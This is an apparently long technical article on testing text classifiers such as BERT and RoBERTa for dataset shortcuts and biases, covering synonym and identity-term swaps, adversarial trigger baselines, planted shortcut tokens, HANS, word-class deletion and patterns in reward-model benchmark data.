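Replacing "maybe" with "perhaps" measures the general effect of swapping a word, since neither word is associated with a label. Replacing "film" with "picture" also removes a word associated with praise. If the effects are additive, swapping a word accounts for 0.05 of the 0.60 fall in log-odds, removing "film" for 0.20, and adding "movie" for 0.35. If replacing "film" with "picture" had also lowered the log-odds by 0.60, the label share of "movie" would explain none of the fall.

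One control can have its own quirks. "Picture", for example, is probably less common than "movie" in most reviews and can also mean a photograph. It's safer to use ten or more controls and check whether the suspected replacement's effect falls outside the range of theirs. The list of controls should be final before anyone looks at the results, so that no one is tempted to drop the ones that cause flips.

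### A random baseline chosen by its results

*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, a paper from May 2026, shows how easily a control can go wrong. The experiment put one word in front of each SNLI hypothesis and measured a classifier's accuracy on pairs with a given correct label. In the paper's tables, random words seem to lower accuracy almost as much as words from a gradient-guided search.

| Correct label → intended wrong label | Accuracy before | "Random" word | Hand-picked word | Searched word |
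|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment → contradiction | 91.0% | sisters, 0.6% | except, 5.1% | mars, 0.1% |
| Entailment → neutral | 91.0% | zombie, 0.2% | spaghetti, 19.6% | joyously, under 0.1% |
| Neutral → contradiction | 88.1% | no, 3.5% | except, 41.2% | cats, 2.6% |
| Neutral → entailment | 88.1% | rats, 10.4% | because, 95.7% | mars, 1.4% |
| Contradiction → neutral | 79.5% | festival, 66.1% | spaghetti, 89.7% | joyously, 59.5% |
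| Contradiction → entailment | 79.5% | talents, 66.7% | because, 69.6% | amusing, 66.1% |

The program sampled the random words from the vocabulary and then selected among them by how much they increased the classifier's error, so they come from a search with random candidates and are not an unselected control. They come within nine points of the searched words in every row. If they were ordinary random draws, this would weaken the case that triggers reveal artefacts in SNLI, because almost any word would work as a trigger.

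The paper doesn't give the number of candidates, but the selected words suggest that there were many. One of them is "no", a well-known sign of contradiction, and a single draw would be unlikely to produce it. In the paper's experiment on film reviews, the "random" phrase for turning positive predictions negative was "pointless sooooo lifeless".

Selection matters because a search can find a damaging word even when few exist. If 1% of the vocabulary could ruin the classifier's accuracy, 100 random draws would include at least one such word 63% of the time, and 300 draws would 95% of the time. Readers can't tell from the tables whether 1% of the vocabulary has this effect or half of it does.

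The hand-picked words come closer to a proper control because the researchers tried fewer than three options for each target, although they chose the words for their expected effect. "Spaghetti" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 19.6% and raised it on contradiction pairs by ten points. A hypothesis that now mentions spaghetti may no longer follow from the premise, so part of the fall on entailment pairs may be correct behaviour.

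The tables also don't show which wrong label the classifier predicted, because accuracy treats all errors the same. "Mars" is listed as a trigger both for turning entailment into contradiction and for turning neutral into entailment. It can hardly push predictions strongly towards both contradiction and entailment, and a fall in accuracy doesn't show that it pushed them towards the intended label. Wallace and colleagues had counted the predicted labels, so their triggers are better evidence of an association.

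A proper random baseline would draw a few hundred words about as frequent as the searched word and report the results for all of them. The searched word would count as unusual only if it did more damage than nearly all the random words on texts not used in the search. For replacement rules, the baseline should replace words instead of inserting them.

### The reversal test

If the classifier associates "film" with praise and "movie" with criticism, replacing "film" with "movie" should lower the positive score of every review, whatever its label, and replacing "movie" with "film" should raise it. If the classifier is only sensitive to word changes in general, both replacements should move its score away from the correct label.

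| Replacement and reviews | If the cause is an association | If the cause is general disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| film → movie, positive reviews | Towards negative | Towards negative |
| film → movie, negative reviews | Towards negative | Towards positive |
| movie → film, positive reviews | Towards positive | Towards negative |
| movie → film, negative reviews | Towards positive | Towards positive |

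The two explanations differ only in the middle rows, where an association strengthens the correct prediction and so produces no flips. A log of only flips omits these rows, so the test needs scores for every text, or at least the number of texts tried under each label.

The "movie" and "film" examples from Ribeiro and colleagues are consistent with an association between the words and the labels. But the researchers report one flip rate for each rule and don't break it down by label, so readers must rely on a few examples instead of counts for each label.

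The test must also use different reviews for each direction. If a program changes "film" to "movie" and then back, it restores the original text, so the score must return to its old value. The reverse replacement is informative only in reviews whose writers used "movie" themselves.

Passing the reversal test shows that the two words push the classifier towards different labels, but not why. Legitimate pairs also pass, since replacing "good" with "terrific" should raise a positive score and the reverse should lower it. The association may also come from pretraining, or from the "unknown" token if one of the words is outside the vocabulary. The test works best when combined with readers' judgements and label counts.

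### Editing out a suspected pattern

UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, tests patterns that a single replacement can't always remove, such as word overlap between two sentences. Each pattern is a short expression that a computer evaluates as true or false for any text. The verification works as follows:

1. Take training examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one associated with it. Check whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often for these than for examples without the pattern.
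2. If it does, have a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite examples so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. Its instructions forbid simply substituting a near-synonym.
3. Run the expression to confirm that the pattern is gone. Have another language model, Qwen3-32B, label the new text without being told the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
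4. Run the classifier on both versions and calculate the change in the probability of the associated label.

For the j-th pair of texts, the change is

Δpⱼ = p(y | edited textⱼ) − p(y | original textⱼ)

where y is the label associated with the pattern. A pattern counts as confirmed if the average change is below −0.03, meaning a fall of more than three percentage points, and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test divides the average change by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the changes divided by √n for n pairs.

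Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns from MNLI on BERT and RoBERTa, training each model three times. The changes in the table are averages over three runs and appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Average change in points | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
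| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
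| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

In this table, the odds ratio of 2.86 is for a list of 21 negation words, but the paper's introduction gives it for "never" alone. All ten patterns passed the screening in step 1 on both models, so only the edits separated the confirmed patterns from the others. The verdicts were the same in all three runs.

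The pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01 failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it, and that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. The second conclusion is right, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Its average change of −7.4 points is larger than the changes for two patterns that passed on BERT. It failed because only 27 pairs were available, which gave a t-value of −1.64. With the same average and spread, 75 pairs would give about −2.7, enough to pass.

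The paper puts the power of this test at 0.34, meaning it would detect a real effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. That figure matches a 5% significance level. At the 1% level that the criteria require, the power would be about 0.15, so the result is better described as inconclusive.

Some edits may have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that 45 had clearly kept their label. The other five changed the meaning slightly, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". If one edit in ten really changed the correct label, and the classifier correctly lowered the original label's probability by 70 points each time, this alone would produce an average change of −7 points, about the size of the smaller confirmed effects. That is a worst case, since the reviewer considered all five borderline.

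RoBERTa provides a partial control because both models received the same edited pairs. For the three patterns confirmed only on BERT, RoBERTa's average change was less than three points. If the edits had changed many correct labels, a competent RoBERTa should have shown larger changes too. BERT's larger changes on these patterns therefore probably come from BERT itself.

There is no such comparison for word overlap, where the edits affected both models. Removing shared words means rephrasing much of the sentence, and a paraphrase can be harder to classify even for a model without a shortcut. The criteria compare each edited text only with its original. Control edits that rephrase as much but keep the overlap would show how much of the 15-point fall comes from removing the overlap.

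Some edits also removed several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. Other edits may have removed too little. In an example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The expression then matched no negation, because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that relies on negation could still have used "cannot", which would make the pattern look less important than it is.

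### Why no sentiment word passed

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the verification on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and the much shorter SST-2. In each, they had found ten patterns of sentiment words, such as "superb" or "terrible". They had enough examples to test eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2. None of the 13 passed, and the average changes were only −0.67 points on IMDB and −0.26 on SST-2. These results come from a single training run of BERT for each dataset.

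They had expected the verification to find no shortcuts and considered this result correct. Sentiment words express what the task measures, whereas word overlap and negation don't determine whether one sentence follows from another.

But the test measures whether a classifier uses a pattern, not whether it should. If a classifier properly relied on "terrible", removing the word would make it less sure of a negative label, and the pattern would pass. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" are clearly relevant to toxicity, and they passed. Removing them from toxic comments lowered the probability of the toxic label by about 66 points on both models, more than removing any other pattern did. So the relevance of sentiment words can't explain why removing them had almost no effect.

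Redundant cues are a more plausible explanation. IMDB reviews average about 231 words, so a review that calls a film terrible usually gives other signs of dislike. The edits also had to preserve the sentiment. If "terrific" was the only praise in a short SST-2 sentence, GPT-4o had to express the praise another way, and BERT could use the new wording. The classifier may rely on each word when it is the main evidence but hardly at all when other evidence supports the same label.

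Using probabilities could also hide an effect. If the log-odds of the negative label fall from 6 to 5, its probability falls by only 0.4 points, from 99.75% to 99.33%. The same fall from log-odds of 0 lowers the probability from 50% to 27%. Sentiment classifiers can be extremely confident, and RoBERTa began at 99.9% in the example from Mozes and colleagues. A change of less than one point in probability may therefore be a substantial change in log-odds.

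Another result in the same paper suggests that BERT had not learned to ignore these words. Ravuru and Srivastava used a method called LEACE to erase the directions associated with the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's internal representations, and accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. This shows that BERT's predictions depend on information closely related to these words. It doesn't prove that BERT uses any particular word because, as they note, the method erases much more than the words themselves.

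A better test would use texts in which the suspected word is the only cue. For example, a program could compare "The film was terrific" with "The film was recent" and measure the change in log-odds. For a suspected shortcut such as "film", it could use reviews with mixed or weak sentiment, where the score can change more. It would also help to remove several related words together, since a large effect from removing them all, after small effects from removing each one, suggests that the words are redundant.

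### Planting a known shortcut

A diagnostic method can miss a real shortcut or report one that doesn't exist, and with ordinary data nobody knows which shortcuts the classifier learned. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting shortcuts in the training data. They tested salience methods, which score how much each word contributes to a prediction, but the same procedure can test word replacements.

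They invented two tokens that didn't occur in the original data. In the simplest version, one token always indicates label 0 and the other label 1. They sampled real texts, inserted a token at a random position, set the label to match it and added the results to the training data, which made the dataset 20% larger. In other versions, a token matters only if another special token is also present, or the order of two tokens determines the label.

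To confirm that a classifier learned the planted rule, researchers can test it on new texts whose label depends only on the tokens. It should reach nearly 100% accuracy, while the same kind of classifier trained on the original data should do no better than chance. Bastings and colleagues tried all three versions of the rule on two sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. BERT scored at least 99.7% and an LSTM at least 99.8%, compared with 50% for the models trained on the original data. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so an ordinary test set would hardly have revealed the shortcut.

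Some popular salience methods did badly at finding even the simple shortcuts, while one that researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. These results are a good reason to test a replacement search the same way before trusting a negative result from it.

The planted tokens make the test easy, however, because they predict the label perfectly and have no synonyms. A more realistic test for replacement rules would use two ordinary words. Suppose half the reviews are positive. A program replaces each "film" or "movie" in the positive training reviews with "film" 60% of the time and "movie" 40% of the time, and does the opposite in negative reviews. About 60% of the occurrences of "film" are then in positive reviews. If the search finds a skew of 80% but not this one, then finding no shortcut in real data rules out only strong shortcuts.

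### Retraining on rebalanced data

The same procedure can test whether a skew in real data caused the flips. Setting both probabilities to 50% makes "film" and "movie" occur about equally often under each label and leaves the rest of every review unchanged. If the skew was the cause, replacing one word with the other should have much less effect on a classifier retrained on these reviews. The comparison needs several training runs on each version of the data, because an effect can disappear by chance.

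Ravuru and Srivastava ran a related test with their inference patterns. They retrained BERT on groups of equal size, so that each pattern occurred equally often with every label, and repeated the measurements with edited pairs. The average change in probability shrank by 60% to 62% in three variants of this method, which supports the claim that the uneven data caused much of the reliance. The remaining reliance may come from pretraining, incomplete rebalancing or side effects of the edits. Retraining the whole model removed no more of it than retraining only the final layer.

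Retraining on altered examples gives weaker evidence that the dataset caused a weakness. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* reports that training a film-review classifier on texts with triggers raised its accuracy under attack from 3.0% to 48.8%, and concludes that the weakness came from the dataset rather than the model. But such training teaches a classifier to ignore triggers whatever made it sensitive to them, so an improvement would be just as likely if the weakness came from the network's design.

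Rebalancing has a milder form of this problem, since balanced examples might also teach a classifier to ignore an association from pretraining. A stronger test is to reverse the skew, so that 60% of the occurrences of "film" are in negative reviews. If the training labels determine the direction of the effect, replacing "film" with "movie" should raise the positive score instead of lowering it. If it still lowers the score, the association more likely comes from pretraining or from other words that occur near "film".

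## Finding the biases that synonym replacement misses

A dataset can still be biased even if a search finds no synonyms that change the classifier's predictions. Suppose a classifier labels nearly every long hypothesis "neutral". Replacing one word with another doesn't change the length, so the search misses this bias. It also misses the bias if the classifier treats "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity, because "Muslim" has no synonym. The search can also miss biases that depend on two words together, on formatting or on a text's topic. To find these biases, the tester has to suspect a particular bias in the data and choose a change that tests for it.

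### Identity words and names

Replacing "gay" with "straight" changes a sentence's meaning, so it would fail the check that synonyms have to pass. It can still reveal a bias, because in many texts the change should not affect the label. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" are equally harmless, but Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report a classifier that gave the first a 98% probability of being toxic and the second 2%.

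Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, had already traced such errors to the training data. Their classifier learned from comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Words such as "gay" were disproportionately common in the toxic comments, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". Slides on Data Council's website list similar scores, including 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam".

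To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues used a synthetic test set, made by a program that fills templates with identity words. The sentences differ only in those words, and the correct label is known in advance. This avoids most of the trouble with checking replacements by hand, but the sentences are short and artificial. The result also depends on the list of words, and the test can't find a bias against a group that the list leaves out.

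A skewed count for "gay" doesn't show how the skew arose. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources: the site's users, the labelers' biases, and how the developers choose which comments to label. Even when the comments really are abusive and every label is correct, the dataset can misrepresent how people use the word elsewhere.

Garg and colleagues turned the replacement of identity words into a general measure. They took the 50 identity terms from the earlier study and swapped them in real comments. For a text x, let Φ(x) be the set of all versions that result from exchanging an identity term in x for another on the list, and let f be the predicted probability of toxicity. A classifier has *counterfactual token fairness* if

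|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

where ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. Few classifiers will meet this for every text, so Garg and colleagues also define a gap, which is the average difference for one text:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that contain an identity term.

Suppose the list has four terms. The scores for "gay" (0.98) and "straight" (0.02) are the reported ones, and those for "Muslim" (0.60) and "Christian" (0.10) are invented. The score for "Some people are gay" differs from the other three by 0.96, 0.38 and 0.88, so the gap, which is the average difference, is 0.74. For "Some people are straight", the differences are 0.96, 0.58 and 0.08, so the gap is 0.54, which is large even though the score of 0.02 is right. A gap therefore shows that the classifier treats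 the terms differently, but the tester still has to check the scores to see which predictions are wrong.

Comparing error rates between groups can miss biases that swapping identity terms reveals. Garg and colleagues point out that two identity terms may occur in entirely different contexts. A classifier can therefore label every real comment that mentions either group correctly and still fail when one term is replaced with the other.

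The main objection to identity replacements is that some of them rightly change the label. "That's so gay" is arguably toxic because people use it as an insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Stereotypes cause the same problem, since a remark that attacks one group may be meaningless about another. Garg and colleagues call these pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals* and warn that requiring equal scores for both sentences could harm the more vulnerable group.

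Their remedy is to analyse non-toxic comments separately. Most replacements make a comment that attacks a group through a stereotype harmless, so its label is likely to change, but they leave an already harmless comment harmless. This hypothesis is reasonable but untested, and a harmless comment can still become an insult if it matches a stereotype about the newly named group. Readers should therefore label a sample of the altered comments, as they would for synonyms, but the meaning doesn't have to stay the same.

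Longer texts are also harder to test, because changing one word may leave others that no longer fit it. Changing "Christians go to church" to "Jews go to church", for example, produces an odd statement, and the oddity itself may affect the classifier's prediction. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that researchers had tested the earlier methods on short texts or on texts with a single identity word, and proposes changing several words at once.

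Testing names requires the same kind of hypothesis. Someone who suspects that a classifier treats a director's name as a sign of praise can replace it with other directors' names, chosen at random to avoid favouring one label. Which names are suitable depends on the task, because the correct label must stay the same. A positive film review stays positive if the director changes, but a news item about a footballer may change topic if the new name belongs to a finance minister.

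### Testing sentences near the test set

Few test texts may contain a particular identity word, and a handful of sentences can give the wrong answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, deal with this by first changing other words in each sentence and only then making the replacement. Their program works in three steps:

1. Hide each word of a test sentence in turn and have a masked language model suggest up to 20 likely words for the gap.
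2. Put each suggestion into the sentence, and repeat until up to k words differ from the original. The results are the sentence's *neighbours*.
3. Exchange the suspected word in every neighbour and record the change in the classifier's score.

The neighbours don't have to mean the same as the original sentence, because the comparison is between two versions of one neighbour. For the pair "actor" and "actress", the measured bias is

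B = average of [f(neighbour with "actress") − f(neighbour with "actor")]

Zhang and colleagues tried this on an LSTM for short film reviews. They kept only test sentences in which a gendered replacement moved the score by less than 0.005, so that an ordinary test would find almost nothing. This left 34 sentences, from which the program made 2,317,635 neighbours by changing up to three words. On the neighbours, most replacements of a male word with the female one raised the positive score noticeably, in line with the results on the full test set. Replacing "actor" with "actress" lowered the positive score on average in the two original sentences but raised it on average in their 141,780 neighbours.

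The huge number of neighbours makes the result look more precise than it is. The 141,780 versions of two sentences share much of their structure and many of their words, so they are far from independent tests. B can also be close to zero when the replacement matters a lot, if it raises the score in half the neighbours and lowers it in the rest. The gap of Garg and colleagues would reveal this because it takes absolute values, but it doesn't show the direction of the bias, so it makes sense to report both measures.

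The same method shows that passing a synonym test can overstate a classifier's robustness. In one example, replacing "film" with "movie" left the prediction for "a deep and meaningful film" unchanged, but it changed the prediction for a slightly different sentence about a "moving film" from positive to negative. Zhang and colleagues also used other researchers' methods to train networks to resist synonym replacement. This training reduced the success rate of the genetic attack on a convolutional network from 62% to 23%. Yet for 96% of the test sentences, the new search found a neighbour, on average 1.3 changes away, whose prediction flipped after a single synonym replacement.

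Some of those flips are probably correct, because the synonym can change the sentiment. In a check of 100 successes, crowd workers thought the synonym had kept the sentiment in 71% of the neighbours and 85% of the original sentences. One published success replaces "bad" with "unhealthy" in front of "high school production of musicals". The search also stops after finding one vulnerable neighbour for each sentence, so the 96% doesn't show how common such neighbours are.

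### Word overlap between two sentences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built the HANS test set in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to detect inference classifiers that rely on word overlap. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. A classifier that treats overlap as proof of entailment gets the other half wrong.

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The table shows accuracy on the pairs in which the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. The examples are invented.

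| How the hypothesis uses the premise | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its words in another arrangement | The lawyer thanked the judge. / The judge thanked the lawyer. | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| An unbroken run of its words | The lawyer near the judge laughed. / The judge laughed. | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| A complete clause from it | If the judge laughed, the lawyer left. / The judge laughed. | 5.3% | 40.7% |

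Both models labelled more than 97% of the entailed pairs correctly, so they had no general difficulty with such sentences. BERT did well on ordinary MNLI pairs but scored 52.4% overall on these, barely more than the 50% it would get by always answering "entailment". RoBERTa did much better when the words were rearranged but still failed on most of the other non-entailed pairs. A tester who used only rearranged words would have thought RoBERTa nearly free of the shortcut.

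Replacing a word with a synonym can flip a prediction by reducing the word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, as may have happened when "racer" replaced "runner" in the SNLI example. A synonym search doesn't identify overlap as the cause, and a log of such flips might contain hundreds of unrelated word pairs, each with few flips and no skew in its label counts. One way to check is to make the same replacement in both sentences. If using "racer" in the hypothesis alone changes the prediction but using it in both sentences does not, the lost overlap is the likelier cause.

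Overlap also affects far more of the data than most single words do. In their MNLI sample, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the two sentences share at least three words in 88.5% of entailed pairs. Their pattern with the highest odds ratio, which combines words like "always" and "never", appears in only 1.0% of contradictions.

### Searching for composed patterns

A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs, too many to test one by one, and a list of pairs would still leave out length and overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava's program UNMASK therefore uses a language model, GPT-4o, to read small batches of training texts without their labels and suggest patterns that seem unrelated to the task. GPT-4o writes each pattern as an expression that a computer can evaluate.

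The program then removes duplicates, corrects faulty expressions and tests each pattern for an association with a label. It keeps a pattern only if the association appears again in texts it had set aside. For CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, GPT-4o made 1,695 suggestions. Removing duplicates and faulty expressions left 223, of which the program selected ten.

CivilComments also has labels for eight identity categories, which the program was not given, so Ravuru and Srivastava could check how many of them each method would rediscover. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the eight. Six of the ten composed patterns contained identity words, and together they covered Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, white and LGBTQ, but not male or female. Most of the other four patterns were unrelated to identity, such as frequent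 use of "you".

The comparison shows that a short list of the most skewed words can miss the most important biases, because insults, which are legitimate signs of toxicity, fill up the list. It is weaker evidence that complex patterns are useful. The six patterns appear to be mostly lists of related words, such as religious or racial terms, so much of their advantage may come from grouping words that are too weakly skewed to rank highly alone. The PMI list also stopped at ten words, and some identity words might have appeared in the top hundred. A tester who already suspected those words would have looked them up directly.

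Earlier research and the prompt may also have guided GPT-4o's suggestions. Researchers have written about identity words in toxicity data since at least 2018, and the prompt asked for biases from data collection and annotation. The statistical test confirms that a suggested pattern exists in the data, but it can't find patterns that GPT-4o didn't suggest. On an unfamiliar dataset, its suggestions could be less complete.

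Discovery and the edited texts for MNLI cost $9.54 in model fees, mostly for the edits. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery stage with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, it took about 32 minutes and cost about $3. This run again found overlap, negation and length, but its top ten omitted two of the patterns that compare the premise with the hypothesis. With either model, the method cannot represent a bias in topic or style, because no simple rule can be used to tell whether a text has a certain style.

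### Length and formatting in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery stage to RewardBench2, the benchmark for reward models. Each item contains a prompt and answers that people chose or rejected, so the program looks for patterns that predict the choice. The next table lists some of the associations it found. The last column is calculated from the published odds ratio and the share in the preceding column.

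| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | Outcome | Share with the pattern | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | about 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | about 41% |
| Safety | An apology | Chosen | 89% | about 24% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 86% | about 21% |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 47% | about 24% |
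| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 84% | about 72% |

The last column matters because rejected answers are common in some parts of the benchmark. In Ties, 84% of long answers were rejected, but so were about 72% of the others. In Focus, long answers fared much worse than the others.

The table describes the benchmark. The analysis did not use a reward model, so whether any reward model relies on these patterns is an open question. The direction of each pattern also matters, since a model that simply preferred long answers would lose points on Focus. Some patterns may be legitimate, because refusals often open with an apology and refusing is the right response to some requests in a safety test.

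To test whether a reward model uses length, a tester could shorten the rejected answers without removing content and see whether their scores rise. To test whether it uses formatting, the tester could have a program turn bullet points into ordinary sentences. In the benchmark's Precise IF section, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical test. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this section may have no surface bias, or may have one that their expressions can't describe.

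### Removing whole classes of words

Another test deletes every word of one class, such as nouns, and measures how much accuracy remains. If the model can still answer when people can't, it must be using something left in the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried this on eight large language models with MNLI and ANLI, an inference dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

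They report the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

For example, a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored 87.8% on ordinary pairs and 72.8% on pairs without nouns. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so the model scored 54.5 points above chance on ordinary pairs and 39.5 points above chance without nouns, which makes R 39.5/54.5, or 72%.

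Language models complicate this measure because damaged text can make them favour one answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs, up from 52%. Where they could, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all pairs before picking the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R from 22% to 49%, so a preference for one label had caused much of the apparent loss.

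The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their performance on MNLI after the nouns were deleted, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. This suggests that MNLI contains cues that survive the deletion. Alternatively, the models may have seen MNLI during pretraining and recognised the pairs even without their nouns, or the answers in ANLI may depend more on nouns.

A search of public pretraining data gave no support to the first. For the four models with downloadable weights, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared pairs whose premises appeared in that data with pairs whose premises didn't. Only seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and those differences were not all in the same direction.

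The researchers' strongest evidence comes from 368 newly written control pairs. The premises come from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, so none of the models can have seen the pairs. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. For some, they followed MNLI's instructions and examples. For others, they had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only pairs on which every label matched. That left 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid known cues, plus 52 pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

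The table gives R in percent.

| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
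| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", reversed the order for every model tested. Memorisation can't explain this, because the pairs were new. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI. It answered only 400 pairs from each, so this result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

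The cue-free hypotheses are longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. Most pairs also have only one volunteer's label, and the difference without nouns is only four points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new MNLI-style pairs exaggerate MNLI's cues. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis scored 65.5% on them, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. The reversal is harder to dismiss, since longer hypotheses alone shouldn't help the models in one test and hurt them in the other.

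These results also make a language model less useful as a comparison for a trained classifier. If both change their answers after a replacement, the replacement may have changed the meaning, or the language model may be using the same cue as the classifier. It can use that cue without being trained on the dataset's labels, because a negation is a plausible reason to guess contradiction.

Keeping accuracy after a deletion doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from biomedical yes/no questions, and five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models had most likely learned the medical facts. Deletion tests show that a model can do without certain words, but finding out what it uses instead takes a further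 experiment.

### What other diagnoses add and cost

Synonym replacement is meant to leave the correct label unchanged, so it can't detect a classifier that fails to change its answer when it should. Gardner et al. (2020) proposed *contrast sets* to test for this. Someone who knows the task makes a small change to a test example that also changes its correct label, such as turning "a moving story" into "a moving story ruined by its ending". A classifier that relies on "moving" will still predict a positive review. People have to write and check every example, and a failure doesn't identify which shortcut caused it.

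*Behavioural checklists* are collections of tests for separate abilities, such as handling negation or ignoring names. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a toolkit for writing them. A person writes templates and a program fills them with many words, so thousands of tests take little more work than a few dozen. The failure rates show which abilities are weak. But the tests cover only what their writers thought of, and template sentences may differ from the texts the classifier normally handles.

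*Influence functions* estimate which training examples contributed most to a wrong prediction, so they are the most direct way to trace an error to the data. If a flip depends on "insipid", for instance, they might identify the favourable reviews that contain it. They require the training data and the classifier's gradients, take a lot of computation for large models, and rely on approximations that can be poor for deep networks. They produce a list of examples, so a person still has to work out what the examples have in common.

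Deleting word classes takes little human labour and can show that a whole benchmark is solvable from leftover cues. All the experiments by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took about 59 hours of GPU time and $126 in fees. However, the results can suggest that function words carry a cue, but not whether "never" or "no" is responsible.

| Suspected bias | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A word with a close synonym, such as "film" | Synonym replacement with controls and label counts | Covers only words with usable synonyms |
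| A word without a synonym, such as "never" | Label counts, then edits that remove the word and keep the label | Edits change other things too |
| An identity word | Swaps from a fixed list, mainly in harmless texts, with a check by readers | Some swaps rightly change the label |
| A name | Swaps with random names of the same kind | The new name may change the topic |
| A bias that few test texts could reveal | The same replacement in neighbouring sentences | Neighbours aren't independent tests |
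| A combination of words | Composed patterns, then edits that remove them | Finds only patterns that someone or some model proposes |
| Word overlap | HANS, or the same replacement in one sentence and then in both | Applies only to tasks that compare texts |
| Length or formatting | Label counts by length and format, then versions with the same content | Shortening can remove content |
| Topic or style | Label counts by topic, then texts on the same topic with different labels | Someone has to define the topics |
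| Cues in one part of the input | A classifier that sees only that part, or deletion of a word class | Doesn't identify the exact cue |
| An error with no obvious cause | Influence functions, then contrast sets to test the explanation | Expensive, and people must interpret the results |

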